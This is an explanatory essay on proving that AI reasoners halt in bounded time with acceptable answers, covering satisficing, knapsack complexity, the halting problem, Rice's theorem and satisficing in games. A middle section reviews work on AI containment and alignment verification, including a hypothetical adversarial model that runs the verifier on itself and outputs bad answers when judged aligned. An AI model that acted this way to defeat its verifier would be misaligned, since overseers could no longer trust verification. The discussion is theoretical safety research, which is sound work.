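# Guaranteeing that an AI reasoner halts with a good-enough answer in bounded time

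## What a guarantee of a good-enough answer in time promises

A reasoner is a program that takes a problem instance as input and computes an answer or an action. Examples include route planners, theorem provers, robot controllers and language models that work through mathematics questions. Many reasoners search by trying possibilities, comparing them and keeping the better ones. The search time can vary enormously between inputs, and on some inputs the search may never end. Engineers usually test the program on many inputs and hope it behaves similarly on the rest. A guarantee instead rests on a proof that covers every input in a stated class, including inputs nobody has tried.

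A proof of this guarantee must establish three things. First, the reasoner halts, meaning it stops after finitely many steps. Second, it halts within a time bound, which is a limit on steps or seconds that can be written down before the run starts. Third, its answer meets a stated standard, which may be well below the best possible answer.

### The three promises on a small example

In the knapsack problem, someone must choose which items to pack so that the total weight stays within a capacity and the total value is as high as possible. Take a knapsack of capacity 10 and four items:

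| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Four items form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, and nine of these fit. The best is B and C, which fills the knapsack exactly and is worth 47. A shortcut is to take items in order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that no longer fits. Under that rule, A goes in first, which leaves no room for B or C, and then D is added. The result is worth 32, about 68% of the best, and leaves three units of capacity empty. It is good enough if the standard is a value of 30, but not if it is 40.

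Suppose the standard is 40. Some one-line programs show how far the three promises come apart.

| Program | Halts | Has a time bound | Returns only acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the empty knapsack. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let the user type a whole number, count down from it to zero, return the empty knapsack. | Yes | No | No |
| Cycle through the 16 sets until one fits and is worth at least 48, then return it. | No | No | Yes |
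| Let the user type a whole number, count down from it to zero, return B and C. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check all 16 sets once and return the best that fits. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The countdown programs halt for any number the user types, but no time limit fixed before the run holds for every number. The program that cycles in search of 48 gets a "yes" for never returning a bad answer because no set is worth 48, so it never returns anything. This case matters in practice because programs that search until they find something good are common. A time bound guarantees halting, but the promises are otherwise independent.

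If the standard were zero, the first program, which returns an empty knapsack, would satisfy all three promises. A guarantee can therefore be valid but nearly worthless, because how much it guarantees depends mostly on the standard.

### Satisficing and bounded rationality

The idea of stopping at a good-enough answer comes from the study of human choice. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed to model choice within the information and computing power that people actually have. Economists at the time mostly modelled a person as an agent who knows the options, foresees their consequences and computes which is best. Simon objected that no evidence showed people doing this when a choice is at all complex. He also suggested that definitions of limited rationality might guide the design of computers, and he soon wrote one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell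 and Cliff Shaw.

*Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) dates the first appearance of the phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1957 book; it does not occur in the 1955 paper. Simon introduced "satisfice" in a companion paper in 1956, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the older idea of an aspiration level, the standard an option must reach, to the psychologists Tamara Dembo and Kurt Lewin in the 1930s.

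Simon's central simplification was to replace a fine scale of values with two grades, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The chooser first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. If the chooser finds one, a satisfactory outcome is certain. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) gave the version most people now know, in which the decision maker stops searching after finding an option that meets the aspiration level and chooses it.

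One can object that a seller who is happy with $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to compare them. He also replied that extra money may matter so little beyond a certain point that two grades approximate the finer scale well enough.

Simon himself pointed out a more serious gap for anyone who wants a guarantee, which is that nothing in the procedure ensures that a satisfactory option exists. A satisficer who wants 48 from the knapsack above will search forever. Simon's psychological remedy was that people lower their aspirations when satisfactory options prove hard to find, and this "would also tend to guarantee" that a solution exists. A fixed rule for lowering the level can turn that tendency into a guarantee. If the satisficer starts at 50, lowers the level by 5 after each fruitless pass through the 16 sets,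 and stops lowering it at zero, the search ends after at most 11 passes, or 176 checks, because the empty knapsack meets a level of zero. In this example, the search finds B and C on the second pass, at level 45. For knapsacks in general, however, the only level certain to be met is zero, down from the initial 50.

Simon also saw that people can satisfice in two ways. They can find the best solution to a simplified model of the world or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach dominates the other. He had used the first approach himself to study how a factory should set production and employment when demand fluctuates. If all costs are quadratic, the best rule is linear and easy to compute. For a real factory, whose costs are only roughly quadratic, that rule is at best satisfactory. Any proof of optimality or near-optimality has the same limit, because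 it covers only the model, and someone has to check separately how well the model fits the world.

Artinger and colleagues, reviewing more than sixty years of research, conclude that how well satisficing works depends on the setting. It typically does worse than optimizing where the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known and the best action can be computed. It can do better than more complex strategies where that computation is out of reach, or where nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. People do seem to satisfice in chess, which is hard but well defined. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) found that hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players fit a satisficing model and contradict maximization. This is evidence about how people behave, and it doesn't imply a minimum quality for any particular move. Proving that an answer is acceptable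 in every case requires a well-defined problem, because the proof must cover everything that might happen.

Machine-learning engineers often combine maximizing with satisficing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, they maximize a classifier's accuracy but satisfice on its false-positive rate and running time, setting an aspiration level for each. The aspiration level for running time acts as a deadline.

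### How running time grows

Choosing what to pack in a knapsack takes longer with fifty items than with four, so a time bound has to depend on the size of the input. Computer scientists usually state the worst-case running time, which is the largest number of steps the program takes on any input of size *n*. A program that checks every possible selection from *n* items has to check 2ⁿ sets. For fifty items that is about 10¹⁵ sets, which a machine checking a billion a second would finish in about thirteen days. The same machine would need some 40 trillion years for a hundred items. Packing items in order of value per unit of weight instead takes little more time than sorting the list.

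An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time stays below a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. By convention, problems that can be solved in polynomial time are called tractable and the rest intractable. The distinction is rough, since an algorithm that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but far too slow to use, though it works well enough for comparing the two ways of packing a knapsack.

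NP-hardness is the standard evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The knapsack problem becomes a yes-or-no question if we ask whether some set of items fits and has a value of at least 40. Anyone can confirm that the answer is yes by adding up the weights and values of B and C. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a similar check that takes polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The knapsack problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

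Satisficing does not always get round this. Simon compared it to linear programming, where a planner can treat "the pay-off must exceed this amount" as one more constraint and stop at the first plan that satisfies them all. For knapsacks, deciding whether any selection exceeds a given value is as hard as the original problem, because anyone who could answer such questions quickly could find the best value by repeated halving. The four items are worth 79 together, so seven well-chosen questions would be enough. Asking for an answer close to the best does not always help either. According to *Defining a Solution*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a near-best answer is much easier to compute than the best for some tasks, but for others an answer guaranteed to be close is just as hard to find.

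NP-hardness concerns how fast the work grows with the number of items in the worst case. A problem with four items is still trivial, and exhaustive search over any finite number n of items still halts within 2ⁿ checks, a bound known in advance. With a hundred items, though, that bound is too large to be useful to anyone with a deadline.

### Correctness and the two senses of "formal methods"

A program's specification sets one condition on the input and another on the output. A program is partially correct if, whenever the input meets its condition and the program halts, the output meets the output condition. It is totally correct if it also halts on every input that meets the input condition. The program that cycles through the sets in search of 48 is partially but not totally correct. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but it is often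 possible to prove this for a particular program.

Total correctness means that a program halts with an answer that meets the standard, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that finds the best packing of a hundred items after 40 trillion years is totally correct, so the time bound needs a separate proof.

Writers use the phrase "formal methods" for two different kinds of mathematics. Software engineers mean proofs about a particular program, usually checked by a computer. Galois, an American company that does this work commercially, describes formal methods as mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, analysing and verifying software. Its *Formal methods + AI* starts their history with a 1949 paper in which Turing considered how to make sure that a routine is right. The phrase can also mean the mathematical analysis of how hard a problem is, whatever program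 one writes for it. Tarek Besold and Robert Robere use it in that sense in the subtitle of their 2016 chapter, *When Thinking Never Comes to a Halt*, which argues from complexity theory that AI systems should stick to problems that are tractable when some parameter is small, or that allow good approximation.

A theorem about the knapsack problem applies to every program that tries to solve it, but it cannot rule out a typing error in the program a company ships. A machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification can rule out errors that would violate that specification. Such a proof does not make an NP-hard problem any easier, so if no fast program can meet the required standard, there is none to verify.

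### Decisions in sequence

Packing a knapsack is a single choice. A robot or a trading program makes a series of them, and each choice changes the situation for the next. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, and not on how the process got there. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. Its value from a starting state is the expected sum

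E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds *R* in size, the sum cannot exceed *R*/(1 − γ), even when the process runs for ever. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10.

Simon's house seller faces a problem of this kind. The state is the day and the current offer, the actions are to accept or refuse, and the reward is the sale price. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the amount the seller can expect after refusing and then setting prices optimally. The calculation runs backwards from the last day. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely, and must accept the offer on day three. Day three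 is then worth $15,000 on average, so that is the acceptance price for day two. Day two is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on day one the seller should accept only $18,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the acceptance price on day one falls to $13,950, and the seller should also accept $15,000 that day.

The calculation requires the probabilities of all later offers, and Simon doubted that real sellers have them. A seller without them starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts it. Even for a seller who knows every probability, the three-day rule without discounting guarantees only a sale by the third day for at least $12,000, though it brings in about $16,670 on average.

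## Halting: what cannot be decided and what can be built in

Simon's house seller is certain to stop by the third day because the rules of the sale allow only three days. A program has no such deadline unless its designer sets one. No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing proved this in 1936, and Alonzo Church reached the result independently. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some program always halts and answers every instance of it correctly. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input, is undecidable.

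### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose there is a checker called Halts that takes the text of any program P and any input x, always stops, and returns "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if P runs forever. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program P and uses Halts to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Halts returns "yes" and stops if it returns "no".

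When Contrary runs on its own text, Halts returns the wrong answer either way. If Halts returns "yes", Contrary loops forever, and if it returns "no", Contrary stops. The argument doesn't depend on how Halts works, so it rules out every candidate for Halts.

Running the program settles the question only if it stops. After a year of watching it, you still cannot tell whether it will stop tomorrow, and very small programs can run for a very long time. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives examples among Turing machines, a simplified model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. One machine with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six, found in 2010, takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

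In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends on what a program computes rather than on how its text is written, and if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers "returns an acceptable answer on every input" but not "the text is under a thousand characters long".

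No checker can decide, for every program, whether it always halts with an acceptable answer (total correctness). For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that, on any input of its own, first runs P on x and then returns an acceptable answer. Q is totally correct exactly when P halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Partial correctness, which requires only that any answer returned be acceptable, is also undecidable. If Q instead returns an unacceptable answer after running P, it is partially correct exactly when P never halts on x.

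Both theorems concern arbitrary programs. A proof that a particular program halts, such as a countdown from ten to zero, can take a single line. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof.

Even a simple loop can be hard to prove finite, so CSER was too optimistic when it also wrote that engineers almost never need to think about whether their programs will halt. One such loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Every number anyone has tried gets there, but nobody has proved that all of them do. A designer who needs a guarantee has to use loops that can be proved to end, for example with a ranking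 function, which is a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall for ever.

### From containment to machines that halt

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. They showed that no computable function can decide whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. Their proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine in isolation and then takes a harmful action. This program does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem. They concluded that no computable containment strategy can block every harmful run and allow every harmless one.

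To extend their result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues had to assume that it can run any program. CSER objected that engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The result also does not rule out a gatekeeper that allows only the runs it can prove harmless. Such a gatekeeper would never allow a harmful run, but it would block some harmless ones, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment.

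In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from a similar result but draw a more constructive conclusion. They treat an AI model as a program M that turns an input i into an output o. They also assume a judge program J that takes i and o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. J must reject at least one output overall and accept at least one output for every input. They call a model aligned if J accepts its output on every input. They set aside the main practical difficulty, which is writing a J that captures what people want.

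They next argue that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, but they also describe an adversarial model that works like Contrary. It could contain the verifier's code, run it on its own text, and produce a bad output if the result is "aligned" and a good one if it is "misaligned". They conclude that engineers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models and instead build models from a finite set of parts and operations, each with its own proof.

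This works well for halting. An ordinary neural network performs additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Each takes finite time, and a fixed number of layers takes a fixed amount of computation. Programs that halt still halt when they run one after another. Acceptability is harder to preserve. In the knapsack example, one part might return A and another B. Each fits within the capacity of 10, but together they weigh 11. Melo and colleagues require operations that preserve the desired property, and finding them is hard for most standards of quality.

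Loops can also undo the halting guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an agent program may call the model repeatedly until it reaches some goal, and nothing ensures that this outer loop ends either. The paper's remedy is a counter that forces a stop, or an internal parameter that drives the model into a final state it cannot leave.

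Every loop needs such a limit, and the limits of nested loops multiply. An agent that makes at most 50 passes, each producing at most 4,000 pieces of text, produces at most 200,000 pieces. But limiting the number of passes guarantees that the agent halts only if each pass ends. If the agent runs code written by the model and that code loops forever, the counter never reaches 50.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a softer mechanism, a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t and eventually exceeds every possible reward. These two conditions don't guarantee halting. Suppose the reward after t steps is 10 − 2/(t + 1) and the cost is 11 − 1/(t + 1). The cost keeps rising and always exceeds every reward, but the utility of stopping at step t is −1 − 1/(t + 1), which increases with each step, so a system that maximizes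 it always gains by continuing. The exponential cost they propose for practical use avoids this, because each further step eventually adds more to C(t) than any reward could offset. Even then, the guarantee depends on the system actually maximizing that function, whereas an enforced counter stops it regardless.

The design ends with a filter. Once M halts, the system runs J on the output. The system returns the output if J accepts it, and otherwise returns a dummy output that J accepts. For any M that halts, every returned output therefore passes J. The filter depends on the halting guarantee, because if M might run for ever, J might never receive an output.

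### Does guaranteed halting make quality decidable?

Melo and colleagues also make the broader claim that once it is decidable whether a system halts, its other properties, especially alignment, become decidable too, though deciding them may take a lot of computation. This is false if inputs can be of any length.

Suppose every input has both acceptable and unacceptable answers. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether its answers are always acceptable. To prove this, let P be any program that takes no input, and let M be a program that takes a whole number i and runs P for i steps. If P has stopped by then, M returns an unacceptable answer, and otherwise it returns an acceptable one. M always halts because it runs only i steps of P, but its answers are all acceptable exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether M's answers are always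 acceptable would therefore solve the halting problem.

Suppose, for example, that P checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved or refuted it. M obviously halts on every input, but showing that it always answers acceptably would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

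The argument still works if M runs P for only as many steps as M's input has characters, which makes M's running time roughly proportional to the length of its input. The adversarial model that Melo and colleagues describe supports a similar conclusion. It halts whenever the verifier does, so a verifier that always halts must be wrong about at least one model that always halts.

*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) proves a standard form of the result. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop starts. All such programs halt. The restriction excludes some computable functions, but only ones whose running time outgrows every primitive recursive bound, and those bounds include towers of exponentials far beyond any deadline. The table compares some questions about these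 programs with the same questions about arbitrary programs.

| Question | Program built to halt | Arbitrary program |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on every input? | Decidable (always yes) | Undecidable; no search is sure to confirm either answer |
| Does it return 0 on input 0? | Decidable | Undecidable; a search can confirm a "yes" |
| Does it return 0 on some input? | Undecidable; a search can confirm a "yes" | Undecidable; a search can confirm a "yes" |
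| Does it return 0 on every input? | Undecidable; a search can confirm a "no" | Undecidable; no search is sure to confirm either answer |

If 0 stands for an acceptable answer, the bottom row is the claim that a reasoner always answers acceptably. If the reasoner is guaranteed to halt, a false claim is easier to expose, because a tester who tries the inputs in order will eventually reach a bad answer. With an arbitrary program, the tester might wait forever on an input that produces no answer.

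Halting does make it decidable whether the answer to one given input is acceptable, since one can run the program and then the judge. A filter needs only this check, so a filter on M can catch any bad answer as it comes out, even if nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) identifies exactly which properties are decidable in restricted languages of this kind, including those for functions computable in polynomial time. One of the two basic kinds of decidable condition fixes finitely many of the program's outputs. For example, if a judge rejects only one answer to one input, running the program once on that input shows whether its answers are always acceptable.

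Other conditions limit the complexity of the program's outputs. If all programs in the language are numbered, the complexity of the first n outputs is the number of the first program that reproduces them. The condition requires this complexity to stay within a limit that grows with n. This is decidable because program number i reproduces its own outputs, so their complexity is at most i, and a checker has to examine only the finitely many values of n for which the limit is below i. Hoyrup proved that every decidable property can be built from these two kinds of condition. The counterexample shows that always answering acceptably is not decidable when every input has some answer that the judge rejects.

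### Inputs of fixed size

The claim does hold for the leading example in Melo and colleagues, a neural network whose input always has the same length. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker can run M and J on each. For 20 bits that means 1,048,576 runs, or about 17 minutes at a thousand a second. For 64 bits it would take almost 600 years at a billion a second, and a message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable and point to a 2023 method by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly, so that a checker may be able to handle a whole region at once.

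Shortcuts like this depend on the structure of the program, and probably none works quickly for all programs. Suppose M reads its L input bits as a selection from L items. It gives an unacceptable answer if the selection fits in the knapsack and reaches a target value, and an acceptable one otherwise. M runs quickly on every input. All its answers are acceptable exactly when no selection that fits reaches the target, so a polynomial-time checker for all such programs would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

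Halting itself also becomes decidable on a real computer, but again only with a lot of computation. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. With a million bits, this check could take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Melo and colleagues recommend limits of around 2⁸⁰ steps and call that tractable, but 2⁸⁰ steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

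### Halting within t steps

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a program P stops on input x within t steps. It is decidable because one can run P on x for up to t steps and return "yes" if it stops and "no" if it doesn't. Matos uses this kind of test throughout his proofs, and M in the counterexample runs one on every input.

The test can take about t steps, and no checker can be much faster on every program. Suppose a checker called Quick always correctly decides whether a program stops within t steps, and let t be a billion. Contrary can be changed to use Quick to check whether P, given its own text, stops within a billion steps. As before, Contrary loops for ever after a "yes" and stops after a "no". When Contrary runs on its own text, "yes" would be wrong, since Contrary would then loop for ever. "No" is right only if Contrary takes more than a billion steps to stop. Quick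 must take nearly all of those steps, because Contrary does little besides run Quick. So Quick needs almost a billion steps here.

We can tell whether some programs will meet a deadline without running them. A countdown from ten billion, for example, takes more than a billion steps. For an unfamiliar program, though, there may be no better way to find out than to run it until it finishes or the deadline passes.

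A time bound that must hold on inputs of every size is even harder to check. Given a program P, we can build a second program that, on an input of length n, runs P for n steps. If P is still running, the second program stops. Otherwise, it counts to n³ and then stops. The second program always halts, but its running time stays below a constant times n² exactly when P never stops. So no checker can decide whether a program runs in quadratic time, even if the program is known to halt. A designer can instead build in the bound with a counter that stops the program after n² steps.

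### What a timer secures

If a timer can interrupt every part of a reasoner, the reasoner halts within a bound known in advance. We can prove this without examining how the reasoner searches, so the proof doesn't establish what the search will have found. In the knapsack example, B and C together are the only selection that fits and is worth at least 40. A program that tries the 16 sets in random order and stops after eight checks will find that selection half the time.

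A judge can detect the other half by adding up weights and values. The filter must then return a dummy output worth at least 40, and the only packing that qualifies is B and C. A designer who already has that packing does not need the search. Melo and colleagues assume that every input has an acceptable output, but a filter with a deadline also needs a quick way to produce one, which is the main difficulty in designing a fallback answer. This is easy if the judge accepts a refusal such as "no packing found". Every run then ends on time with an output that the judge accepts, but half the time that output is a refusal and the user gets no packing.

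## Defining good enough: thresholds, ratios and error bounds

If "no packing found" is an acceptable answer to every knapsack problem, any program can meet the standard. Under a stricter standard, that answer would be acceptable only when no good packing exists, which requires an exact definition of "good". Most guarantees use one of four definitions, or a mixture of them.

### Four standards

Let v(x) be the value of an answer x, and let OPT be the value of the best answer.

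| Standard | Condition on the answer x | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold t | v(x) ≥ t | Whether any answer reaches t |
| Ratio α, between 0 and 1 | v(x) ≥ α · OPT | An upper limit on OPT |
| Additive error ε | v(x) ≥ OPT − ε | An upper limit on OPT, and the unit of value |
| Probability 1 − δ | x meets one of the conditions above with probability at least 1 − δ | What is random, and with what probabilities |

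If the numbers are costs, so that less is better, the inequalities point the other way.

In the knapsack of capacity 10, taking items in order of value per unit of weight gives A and D, worth 32. The best packing, B and C, is worth 47. The first packing therefore meets a threshold of 30, with a ratio of 0.68 and an additive error of 15. A program can check the threshold by adding the two items' values, 30 and 2. To calculate the ratio and the error, it also needs the best value, 47, which it usually doesn't know until it has solved the problem.

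We can use an upper bound on OPT in place of OPT itself. If we could cut items into pieces, the best load would be all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 49.2. Allowing cuts can't lower the best value, and whole items have whole values, so no real packing is worth more than 49. Hence 32 is at least 65% of the best value and at most 17 short of it. These bounds are looser than the true ratio and gap, but proving them takes only one pass through the sorted list.

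Changing how value is measured affects ratios and additive errors differently. Converting dollars to cents turns an error of 15 into 1,500 but does not change the ratio. If a courier also earns a flat fee of 100 per trip, the comparison becomes 132 against 147. The error is still 15, but the ratio rises from 68% to 90% even though the courier has packed the same things. When the best value is zero or negative, a ratio means very little.

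A probabilistic guarantee needs a stated source of randomness. The source may be the program's own choices. For example, the program that tries eight of the 16 sets in random order reaches 40 with probability 1/2, and ten independent runs all miss with probability 1/1,024. Those ten runs can take 80 checks, though, while checking every set once takes only 16. The inputs may also be random, in which case a claim such as "acceptable for 95% of customers" holds only while new customers resemble those in the model.

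Simon's house seller receives three random daily offers, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. The rule with the highest average, about $16,670, brings in at least $15,000 with probability 25/27, or about 93%. A seller who needs $15,000 to clear a debt can do better by taking the first offer that covers it. This rule fails only if all three offers are $12,000, so it succeeds with probability 26/27, or about 96%, though its average is lower, at about $16,330. Proving that a rule has the highest average therefore does not show that this seller should use it.

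### A threshold can be as hard as the optimum

A reasoner with a threshold can correctly reply with either an answer that reaches it or "none exists". If the threshold is 40, it can return B and C. If the threshold is 48, it has to return "none exists", which is harder to justify. The upper limit of 49 doesn't rule out a set that reaches 48, so proving that none does requires checking all nine sets that fit or finding an argument that covers them all. A reasoner that runs out of time can only return "not found". That is a weaker claim, and a sound reasoner must distinguish the two, because a user who reads "none exists" will stop looking.

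Deciding whether some packing reaches t is NP-complete. It is in NP because a packing that reaches t is easy to check, and it is NP-hard because the partition problem can be turned into it. The partition problem asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, and Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-complete. Each number becomes an item whose weight and value both equal that number, and the capacity and the threshold are both half the total. For 3, 4, 5 and 6, half the total is 9. A packing that fits weighs at most 9, and one that reaches the threshold is worth at least 9. Since weight equals value, a packing that does both adds up to exactly 9, as 3 and 6 do. A fast program for threshold knapsacks would therefore solve the partition problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

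Repeatedly halving the range also recovers the optimum from threshold questions. In the original knapsack, OPT lies between 0 and 79. Asking whether a packing can reach 40, 60, 50, 45, 47 and 48 gives yes, no, no, yes, yes and no, so OPT is 47. To find the packing, we remove one item at a time and ask whether the rest can still reach 47. They can without A, so we discard it. They can't without B, so we put it back. The same test keeps C and discards D, so the packing is B and C. Finding the value took six questions, and finding the packing took four more. Each extra digit in the total value adds three or four questions.

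A fixed additive error doesn't help with knapsacks either. Suppose a fast program always came within 10 of the best. Multiply every value by 11 before running it. Every packing is now worth a multiple of 11, so a packing within 10 of the best must be the best. (A ratio does help here, as the section on approximation explains.)

Many individual thresholds are still easy. The shortcut reaches 30 immediately, and the limit of 49 immediately rules out 50. Thresholds close to the optimum are hard, and nobody knows the optimum beforehand.

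### A game in which enough costs less than best

Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, found a problem where settling for a threshold does save work. Two players push a token along arrows between a finite number of states. Each state belongs to one player, who picks the next arrow. Every arrow has a whole-number cost, and the play goes on for ever. Its total cost is

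*w*₀ + *w*₁/*d* + *w*₂/*d*² + …,

where *w*ₖ is the cost of arrow *k* and *d* > 1 is the discount factor. (Here *d* divides later costs, where γ multiplied later rewards, so *d* = 1/γ.) One player wants a low total and the other a high one. Such a game can model a robot in a building where a person may do anything at all.

The optimization problem is to compute the total that each player can hold the other to. The satisficing problem is to decide, given a threshold *t*, whether the minimizing player has a strategy that keeps the total at or below *t* whatever the opponent does. The definition also covers strict inequalities and the maximizing player. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to finish before its battery runs out, where looking only for the plan that uses the least power is needlessly restrictive.

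Value iteration, the usual method for computing the optimum, finds the best total for a game of one move, then two moves, and so on. To get the best total for *k* + 1 moves, it adds each available arrow's weight to 1/*d* times the best *k*-move total from the state the arrow leads to, and takes the best sum. If every weight is at most μ in absolute value, the total after *k* passes is within μ/((*d* − 1)*d*ᵏ⁻¹) of the true optimum.

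This error never reaches zero, but the method can still find the exact optimum. Both players have best strategies that depend only on the current state, so the best play soon enters a loop and repeats it. If *d* is an integer, the total for that play is a fraction with a denominator below *d*²ⱽ, where V is the number of states. Two different fractions of this kind are more than 1/*d*⁴ⱽ apart. Each pass shrinks the error by a factor of *d*, so after roughly 4V passes only one such fraction remains possible. Bansal and colleagues also proved that the number of passes must grow at least linearly with V in the worst case. For example, if the only cost in a chain of states lies V moves away, the first V − 1 passes don't reach it.

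The linear count treats μ as fixed. For *d* of 2 or more, the derivation adds about log μ/log *d* passes, which matters only if the costs are gigantic. Bansal (2020), in the thesis *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning*, had sketched a game that needs a quadratic number of passes. By this derivation, the number of digits in the costs of such a game must also grow quadratically.

Value iteration can satisfice by stopping as soon as *t* falls outside the range known to contain the optimum. With *d* = 2 and μ = 5, five passes are enough if *t* is 1 away from the optimum, and 15 if it is 0.001 away. If *t* equals the optimum, it never falls outside the range, so the method has to run to completion. In the worst case, satisficing this way therefore takes as long as optimizing, for the same reason that a threshold of 48 is harder to decide than 50 in the knapsack.

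### Counting the gap with a finite machine

The faster method keeps only a running number. For example, with *d* = 2, costs between −5 and 5, and a threshold of 3, the method starts by subtracting 3 from the first cost. At each later move, it doubles the number and adds the new cost. This number, called the gap, measures how far the total so far is above the threshold, in units of the current move. If the costs begin 4, 1, −2, the gap goes 1, 3, 4.

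Suppose the next cost is 1, which makes the gap 9. Even if every later move costs −5, the gap will keep growing, first to 13 (double 9, minus 5). The same is true of any gap above 5, so the total is bound to exceed 3. Once the gap is −5 or lower, the total can't exceed 3, whatever costs follow. That leaves only ten whole-number gaps for which the outcome is still undecided. So a machine with about a dozen states, called a comparator automaton, can read the costs one by one, forever, and reject exactly the plays whose total exceeds 3.

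We now combine the game with the machine, so that each position records both where the token is and what the gap is. The minimizing player has to avoid the hopeless positions. To check whether this is possible, the method first marks all of them. It then marks any position where the opponent can move to a marked one, and any position where all of the minimizing player's moves lead to marked ones, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting position stays unmarked, the player can keep the total at or below 3 by always moving to an unmarked position. Otherwise, no strategy can guarantee that bound. The method therefore proves whether a strategy exists, and it handles each arrow only once.

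Its running time is of the order of (V + E) · μ · *n*, where E is the number of arrows and *n* is the length of the threshold written in base *d*. Bansal and colleagues' headline figure, O(V + E), treats μ and *n* as constants. Value iteration takes of the order of V · E steps if every sum counts as one step, and V² · E if longer numbers take longer to add. Rewriting the costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies μ by 100, so the comparator has a hundred times as many gaps to track, while value iteration with *d* = 2 needs about seven more passes.

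They prove a separation between satisficing and value iteration, but other methods for finding the optimum exist. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick showed in 2013 that strategy iteration, which starts with some strategy and keeps improving it, takes polynomial time for any constant discount factor. No lower bound rules out a method that finds the optimum as fast as satisficing. Repeated halving, as with the knapsack, could also find the optimum, but it would take a number of questions proportional to V, with thresholds up to about V digits long, and so lose the advantage over value iteration. Satisficing therefore saves computation for a user who has one threshold in mind, preferably a short one.

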